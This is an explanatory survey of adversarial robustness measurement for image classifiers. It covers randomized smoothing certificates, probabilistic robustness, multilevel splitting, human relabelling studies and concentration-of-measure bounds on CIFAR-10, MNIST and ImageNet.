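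Abstentions also matter after deployment. An adversary can move an image close to the edge of its certified radius, where f may return the correct label for only slightly more than half of the copies. The certificate still holds for g, an ideal classifier that uses unlimited copies, but PREDICT only approximates g and will often abstain because the lead is too small. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the correct label keeps a clear lead.

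### What remains uncertain

The ImageNet result depends on estimates at three levels.

| Source of error | Effect on the 49% | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| A limited number of noisy copies | False certificates could account for about 1 point | More copies, or a lower failure rate |
| A sample of 500 images | ±4.4 points | More images |
| A certified radius below the true one | Unknown, but robust accuracy can only be higher | A proof that uses more than p_A |

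Cohen and colleagues give an example where the certified radius greatly understates g's robustness. The input is one number, σ is 1, and the base classifier returns −1 between −0.61 and 0.61 and +1 everywhere else. At x = 0, the noise moves the input out of the middle interval about 54% of the time, so g returns +1 with a certified radius of only 0.1. For any other x, the noisy input lands in that interval less often, so g returns +1 there too, and no perturbation can change its label. Sampling more noisy copies wouldn't increase the radius, because 0.1 is already the radius for the exact value of p_A.

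Certified accuracy thus gives only an upper limit on g's gap, as it does with an ordinary verifier. A lower limit still requires attacks on g, and confirming that an attack succeeded also takes many noisy copies.

### The gap belongs to the smoothed classifier

None of these figures describes the base classifier f. There may be an adversarial example for f right beside x, in a region so small that the noise almost never lands there. This example would count towards f's gap but hardly affect g.

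Each σ also gives a different classifier. Cohen and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set at four noise levels. Standard accuracy in the table counts abstentions as errors, so the limits on the gap are again slightly too low.

| σ | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.5 | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 0% | 83 points |
| 0.25 | 77% | 42% | 35 points |
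| 0.50 | 66% | 43% | 23 points |
| 1.00 | 47% | 34% | 13 points |

With 100,000 copies and σ = 0.12, no image can have a certified radius above 0.46, so the first row would show 0% however robust the classifier was. The last row has the smallest limit on the gap, but that classifier misclassifies more than half of the unaltered images.

The certificates are also for the ℓ2 norm. The largest ℓ∞ ball that fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 around an ImageNet image has a radius of about a third of one colour step, whereas RobustBench lets the adversary change every value by four steps. Other kinds of noise give certificates in other norms. For example, uniform noise gives certificates in ℓ1.

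### Fewer noisy copies

CERTIFY took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on the graphics processor that Cohen and colleagues used. Certifying all 50,000 validation images would have taken about 64 days, which helps explain why they tested 500.

Most images don't need 100,000 copies. If f gives the top label to 99% of the first thousand, there is little doubt that p_A is above 90%. But an experimenter can't keep checking an ordinary confidence interval and stop when it looks good, because each check is another chance to be misled. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) solves this with confidence sequences, which give a new interval after every copy. With 99.9% probability, all the intervals are correct at once.

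One of his constructions uses an imaginary gambler for each possible value of p_A. The gambler bets on whether the next noisy copy will get the top label, at odds that are fair if that value is the true one. In a fair game, the gambler has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000 times the starting stake, so the program rules out any value whose gambler does. It stops once all the remaining values lie on the same side of the threshold for certifying the image.

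On CIFAR-10, this method needed an average of 531 copies per image to decide whether it could certify a radius of 0.5, and 2,169 for a radius of 1.25. An earlier adaptive method needed 1,976 and 3,593 for the same radii. Images with p_A very close to the required value still take many copies, and each decision applies to only one radius.

If each ImageNet image needed about 2,000 copies, certifying the whole validation set would take a little over a day. The sampling error from the test images would shrink from ±4.4 points to about ±0.4. In 2024, Voráček described smoothing as the strongest certification method available. His improvements reduce the computation needed to estimate p_A and make the estimate slightly tighter, but they don't change what can be proved from p_A using the theorem.

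### Asking how often instead of whether

The other approach keeps the classifier but measures the probability that a random perturbation from the ball produces an error, as Webb, Rainforth and colleagues do in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). They argue that a yes-or-no answer gives too little information about a network that isn't perfectly robust, and that most applications can accept some risk. This kind of measure is called probabilistic robustness.

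The error rate under random noise, averaged over the data distribution, is as easy to measure as standard accuracy. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, found that one random perturbation per test image is often enough to estimate this rate. Each pair of an image and a perturbation is an independent draw, so the usual binomial confidence interval applies.

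Papers define probabilistic robustness in different ways. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) calls a network probabilistically robust if it is robust with at least a chosen probability over the input distribution. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) tests, for each image, whether the share of perturbations that cause an error is below a limit, usually 5%. It draws random perturbations until its confidence interval for that share lies entirely above or below the limit. The interval remains valid no matter when the program stops.

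That interval is wide when errors are rare. For a 5% limit and a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, PRoA needs about 3,800 perturbations without an error to certify an image. An experimenter who fixed the number of perturbations in advance would need only 180, because 0.95^180 is below 1 in 10,000.

PRoA's experiments use changes such as rotation, blur and colour shifts instead of ε-balls, which allows a direct comparison of the different questions. Rotations vary only in angle, so searching a grid of angles comes close to checking the worst case. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and rotations of up to 35 degrees, accuracy was 76.8% under random rotations but 26.9% under the grid search. PRoA certified 32.0% of the images at the 5% limit. For the same network and rotations, the measured robustness therefore depends mostly on how many errors the experimenter tolerates.

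### Multilevel splitting

When errors are very rare, plain sampling finds none, so it gives the same result for a rate of one in a trillion as for a rate of zero. Webb and colleagues estimate such rates with multilevel splitting, which replaces one rare event with a chain of common ones. The method dates from work on particle physics in 1951.

For the summing classifier's input with a sum of 5, moving every coordinate up or down by 0.1 at random causes an error about once in 11 million tries. The program draws 10,000 random perturbations and keeps the 1,000 that lower the sum the most, each by about 1.3 or more. It duplicates these until it has 10,000 again, then changes each one at random over many small steps, rejecting any step that would make the reduction smaller than 1.3. The 10,000 are then spread across all the perturbations that lower the sum by at least 1.3.

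About a tenth of these samples lower the sum by 2.3 or more, so the program keeps those and repeats the process. The threshold rises to 3.1, 3.7 and so on, and passes 5 after about seven rounds. Each round multiplies the estimated rate by a tenth, so seven rounds give about one in ten million, close to the true value. For a network, the program uses the margin instead of the sum and stops when the margin reaches zero.

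With the settings that Webb and colleagues used for small networks, each round takes about 10 million runs of the network. Estimating a rate of one in a trillion would therefore take about 12 rounds, or 120 million runs, while plain sampling would need a trillion runs on average to find a single error. If the ball contains no adversarial example, the margin never reaches zero, so the program stops and reports a rate of zero once its estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

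Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A verifier had already settled 500 questions about it, and 172 of them had a counterexample. Splitting found a counterexample for all 172 in runs of about three seconds each. Plain sampling with ten billion draws took about three minutes per question and missed eight of the 172.

This network has only six inputs, so the result may not carry over to images. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, splitting agreed with plain sampling wherever errors were common enough for plain sampling to work, but for much rarer errors there was nothing to compare it with. The method also needs more steps per round as the number of inputs grows. Cohen and colleagues decided against using it because it appeared to lack formal high-probability guarantees.

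When used to measure the gap, splitting is another attack, so a reported rate of zero doesn't prove robustness. In one experiment on MNIST, the minimum rate it could report was about 10^−109, but any smaller nonzero rate would still mean that the ball contains an adversarial example. Splitting also relies on the margin for guidance. If a network's score stays flat until ten inputs have all passed 0.9, as in the earlier example, splitting gets no more guidance than a gradient attack does.

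### Why a low error rate doesn't limit the gap

A correctly labelled input counts towards the gap however small the adversarial part of its ball is. The average error rate can therefore be close to zero while the gap is as large as the standard accuracy.

For the summing classifier, random moves of 0.1 per coordinate raise the variance of the sum from 100 to 101, so accuracy falls from Φ(2) to Φ(20/√101), a loss of about 0.05 percentage points. An adversary with the same ℓ∞ radius lowers accuracy by 13.6 points.

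Wang and colleagues found a much larger difference in trained networks. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of about 8/255. The noise is uniform over the ball, and the attack is seven-step PGD.

| Training | Unaltered images | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 89.4% | 0.0% |
| On random noise, radius about 8/255 | 92.2% | 92.4% | 0.2% |
| On random noise, radius about 25/255 | 87.9% | 88.1% | 3.0% |
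| Adversarial | 88.1% | 88.1% | 40.1% |

Random noise lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 3.5 points, while the attack lowers it by all 92.9 points, to zero. The 3.5-point drop is a valid lower bound on the gap, since every image that the network misclassifies only after noise is added has an adversarial example, but the bound is nearly useless.

The second network is slightly more accurate on noisy images than on unaltered ones, which is possible because random noise can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Its drop in accuracy under noise is therefore negative, which is impossible for the gap between standard and robust accuracy.

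These results also show how different a base classifier can be from its smoothed version. Two networks in the table were trained on noisy images and have almost no robustness of their own. Cohen and colleagues also train their base classifiers on noisy images, but they use Gaussian noise.

### When the error rate matters more

If nobody chooses the perturbations to cause errors, the error rate on random samples may be the better measure. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend give the example of a self-driving car's camera, which may shake on a bumpy road and produce rotated or blurred images.

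Wang and colleagues describe a choice between two networks that diagnose disease from scans made on different hospitals' equipment. The first is fully robust on 80% of scans, but noise often causes errors on the rest. The second withstands 95% of random perturbations overall but is fully robust on far fewer scans. If noise causes the first network to err half the time on the remaining 20%, it misdiagnoses 10% of noisy scans, compared with 5% for the second. Patients are then better off with the second network, even though an adversary could make it misdiagnose more scans.

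The rate also provides information that a yes-or-no verdict does not. Webb and colleagues trained an MNIST network to be robust at a radius of 0.1 and tracked its error rates at larger radii as training progressed. Robustness at 0.2 improved, but robustness at 0.3 began to decline after about 20 rounds of training. The verifier they used for comparison ran out of memory at both larger radii.

The error rate measured by random sampling depends on which perturbations the experimenter considers likely. Uniform noise makes every point in the ball equally likely, which isn't true of noise from a real camera. The gap is defined without any assumption about how likely each perturbation is. Webb and colleagues accept that when there is an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest adversarial example may matter more than how common such examples are.

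## Does a measured gap show a fault in the classifier?

If a small perturbation changes a classifier's correct answer, the classifier is usually at fault. But if the perturbation turns a picture of a 3 into a picture of a 5, a classifier that changes its answer from 3 to 5 is right. The usual definition of ε-robust accuracy still counts this as a failure, because it compares every answer in the ε-ball with the correct label of the original picture.

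Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, compare this definition with an alternative. Let c(x) be the true label of x. The two versions of robust error are

constant in the ball: P[ f(x′) ≠ c(x) for some x′ within distance ε of x ]

exact in the ball: P[ f(x′) ≠ c(x′) for some x′ within distance ε of x ]

The constant-in-the-ball error is one minus the usual robust accuracy. The exact-in-the-ball error compares the classifier's answer at the perturbed input x′ with the true label of x′ itself.

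### A perfect classifier with a gap of 20 points

Suppose the input is one number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and its true label is positive if the number is at least 0.5 and negative otherwise. A classifier with its threshold at 0.5 is never wrong. But with ε = 0.1, a perturbation can push any input between 0.4 and 0.6 across the threshold, so the usual robust accuracy is 80% and the gap is 20 points. The exact-in-the-ball gap is zero, because the true label changes wherever the classifier's answer does.

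Now move the classifier's threshold to 0.52, so that it mislabels the inputs between 0.5 and 0.52.

| Classifier's threshold | Standard accuracy | Gap, constant in the ball | Gap, exact in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 20 points | 0 points |
| 0.52 | 98% | 18 points | 20 points |

Under the usual definition, the worse classifier has the smaller gap. Both classifiers fail somewhere in the ball for 20% of inputs, but the second mislabels 2% of inputs without a perturbation, and those don't count towards its gap. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, the second classifier fails on 22% of inputs, because it fails on every input within 0.1 of the stretch it mislabels.

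The usual definition can also miss errors. Suppose every input is at most 0.4 or at least 0.6, the true threshold is 0.48, the classifier's threshold is 0.5, and ε is 0.09. No perturbation can move an input across the classifier's threshold, so the gap under the usual definition is zero. But the ball around 0.4 contains 0.49, which is truly positive and which the classifier labels negative.

Researchers rarely measure the exact-in-the-ball error because they would need true labels for the altered inputs, whereas the usual definition needs only one label per test image. A 100-step attack on 10,000 images produces a million altered images, none of them labelled. A verifier would need a formula for the true label, which would itself be a perfect classifier. Gourdeau and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage and use the exact-in-the-ball definition for proofs.

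The two definitions agree if the true label is the same throughout every ball. Whether they agree in practice depends on the images and the radius.

### How far apart are the classes?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training and test image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances, leaving out a few duplicates and very noisy images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses only some of ImageNet's classes.

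| Dataset | Radius ε | Closest training pair | Closest test and training pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is more than 2ε, so no two of these balls with different labels overlap. Overlap between classes therefore doesn't force a gap on these datasets at these radii. It does on MNIST at a radius of 0.4, which researchers also use. Two MNIST training images with different labels are 0.737 apart, so the image halfway between them lies in both balls.

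But these are distances between collected images. An image within 8/255 of a cat photograph could look like a dog even if the dataset contains nothing similar. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover the datasets and not the distributions behind them. Someone has to look at altered images to find out whether labels change inside a ball.

### Digits that change class inside a certified ball

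In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to change which digit people see in an image while keeping the image inside the ε-ball. For each of 100 random MNIST test digits, their program searched for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it as a guide for altering the test digit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that kept the changes within the radius.

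Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them gave the digit the same new label.

| ℓ∞ radius | Altered by | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

A classifier that always agreed with these people would have a gap of at least about 88 points at a radius of 0.4, give or take nine points because the sample is small. Tjeng and colleagues measured an exact gap of only 22.85 points at this radius, on a network trained with a provable bound. That network keeps the original label throughout the ball for 51% of test digits. If people would relabel at least one image in 88% of the balls, then for at least 39% of the digits the network gives some image in the ball a label that people would reject.

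A valid proof of robust accuracy concerns only the original labels, so a network can have one and still disagree with people about images that they label differently after the alteration. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network whose developers had proved a robust accuracy of at least 87% at ε = 0.4. On 100 digits altered by a program, the network's answer matched the original label 96% of the time but matched the label people gave the altered digit only 63% of the time. On digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

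Training for robustness made this kind of error more common. On the digits that people had relabelled at a radius of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained against PGD at that radius never agreed with it. There were only about 20 such digits, but the pattern was similar for other robust networks.

These are large radii for simple images. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which ℓ∞ perturbations of 25/255, about three times the usual 8/255, reliably fooled people. They have no comparable measurements at 8/255.

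### What people see in successful attacks on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined the usual CIFAR-10 radius more directly. They trained the network that leads RobustBench's ℓ∞ ranking for CIFAR-10. They also trained many networks of different sizes to predict how far this approach could go. For training images of perfect quality, they fitted

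loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E remains. They estimate that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90%.

To find out why, three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had misclassified. The three people later classified the unaltered versions too. The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four chose its original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest of the invalid images showed no clear object.

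If people correctly labeled all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. This is close to the level the formula predicts, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that perfect robustness is impossible under the current rules. The match could be a coincidence, since E may also reflect limits of the training method.

The invalid images can account for only part of this network's gap. The network labels 9,368 unaltered images correctly but only 7,371 attacked ones, so the gap is 1,997 images. Even if all 727 invalid images were among them, 1,270 would remain, or 12.7 of the gap's 19.97 points. The remainder could be higher, because the ball around an image with an invalid adversarial example may also contain one that still looks like the original class.

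The figure of 727 is uncertain for other reasons too. The three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, 25% below their result on the unaltered ones. They must therefore have mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered images, so some of the 727 may have been unclear before the attack. But the attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might make more images invalid.

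Nobody seems to have published a larger repeat of this study. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes an informal test whose result points the same way. Fort showed a lecture audience two images altered by no more than 8/255 and gave them a short list of labels. Like the attacked network, they mostly saw a road where the original showed a house, and a mountain where it showed the sea. With only two chosen images, the test can show that such changes happen, but not how often.

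In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people identified altered images more than 80% of the time at a radius of 8/255. But a person can notice noise on a picture of a horse and still see a horse, so this result doesn't show how many labels change.

### When the attack leaves the ball

The same note by Fort documents a simpler way for a measured gap to be wrong. In 2024, Jie Zhang, Florian Tramèr and others reported that their attack had cut robust accuracy to almost zero for a defence that Fort had helped to develop. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and limited the change in each round to 8/255. But each round started from the previous round's altered image instead of the original, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and Tramèr both acknowledged the error.

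With the limit enforced, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. He used a stronger version of the defence than the one attacked earlier, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from fixing the bug. If an attack's perturbations stay inside the ball, it can underestimate the gap but not overestimate it. An experimenter can check that they stay inside by comparing each altered image with its original.

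### Is some of the gap unavoidable?

Several theorists have argued that classifiers can't avoid adversarial examples even when true labels never change inside the ball. They start from a classifier's error set, the inputs it mislabels without any perturbation. An adversary succeeds on any input within ε of that set. In some high-dimensional distributions, every set with a probability of even 1% lies close to almost all inputs. This property, called concentration of measure, would give any classifier with a 1% error rate a very low robust accuracy.

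Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated how strong the effect is for real images. They use the exact-in-the-ball definition, so a perfect classifier would have no robust error at all. For a classifier with standard error α,

robust error ≥ the smallest P[ x lies within ε of E ], over all sets E with probability at least α

In the one-number example, robust error depends on where the error set lies. With ε = 0.1, an error set from 0.5 to 0.52 exposes 22% of inputs to attack. If the classifier instead mislabelled the inputs from 0.98 to 1, only the 12% of inputs above 0.88 would be exposed. No other error set of the same size exposes fewer inputs, so a classifier with a 2% error rate has a robust error of at least 12% on this distribution.

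Nobody can search every possible error set for images. For ℓ∞ perturbations, Mahloujifar and colleagues considered only error sets that consist of everything outside a limited number of boxes. Their program finds the training images with the closest neighbours, groups them into clusters and draws a box around each cluster, so the errors lie far from most images. It adjusts how many images the boxes cover until the error set is as large as required, then counts the test images within ε of that set. For ℓ2 perturbations, it builds the error set from balls instead.

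The table compares these sets with trained classifiers from earlier papers.

| Images and radius | Classifier: standard error | Classifier: robust error under attack | Estimated set: standard error | Estimated set: robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1.20% | 10.70% | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | 1.00% | 20.00% | 1.08% | 2.12% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.70% | 52.96% | 14.22% | 29.21% |

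On CIFAR-10, the estimate leaves 23.75 points of the classifier's robust error unexplained, or just under half. It also leaves more than half of the gap unexplained, since the classifier's gap is 40.26 points and the set's is 14.99. On MNIST, concentration explains most of the robust error in the ℓ∞ norm and very little in the ℓ2 norm. Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that concentration can't be the only cause of adversarial examples and that better classifiers may be possible.

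Later classifiers were better. The CIFAR-10 network from Bartoldson and colleagues has a standard error of 6.32% and a gap of about 20 points. Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated a robust error of 18.13% for a set with a standard error of 5.94%, a gap of about 12 points.

Even those 12 points may be avoidable. The program found one set with that robust error, and a better search might find a set with a lower error. The estimate also applies only to classifiers that make at least that many ordinary errors. Yang and colleagues cite other work that, without assuming any ordinary errors, calculated that the lowest possible robust error on standard datasets was zero at typical radii. But a set of images far from all the others might not match the mistakes of any classifier that developers know how to train.

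### What does a certificate mean without a label?

In an evaluation, the experimenter knows the correct label of every test image and certifies only the images that the classifier labels correctly. After deployment, inputs arrive without labels, and an adversary may already have altered them. A verifier can still prove that the prediction is constant in a ball around the received input. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this doesn't prove that the prediction is correct or that the input is unaltered.

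The summing classifier shows how an adversarial example can receive a valid certificate. Suppose an adversary has lowered the sum of a +1 input's 100 coordinates from 5 to −5, so the classifier returns the wrong label, −1. A verifier that receives this altered input can prove that the label stays −1 for every ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 0.05, because none of them can raise the sum to zero.

Cullen and colleagues argue that the existence of a certificate gives no information about whether an input has been attacked. That is true, but a large enough certificate does limit what an attack could have achieved. If the adversary can move an input by at most 0.1 and the certificate covers a radius of 0.1 around the altered input, the original lies inside the certified ball, so the classifier would have given it the same label without the attack. If that label is wrong, the classifier would have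 mislabelled the original too.

This argument holds only if the adversary's changes are limited, which nobody can check from the input alone. An adversary could have started from an image outside the certified ball and made a larger change, or a different kind of change such as a rotation. Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers, who can use the certified radius to work out where not to search. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.
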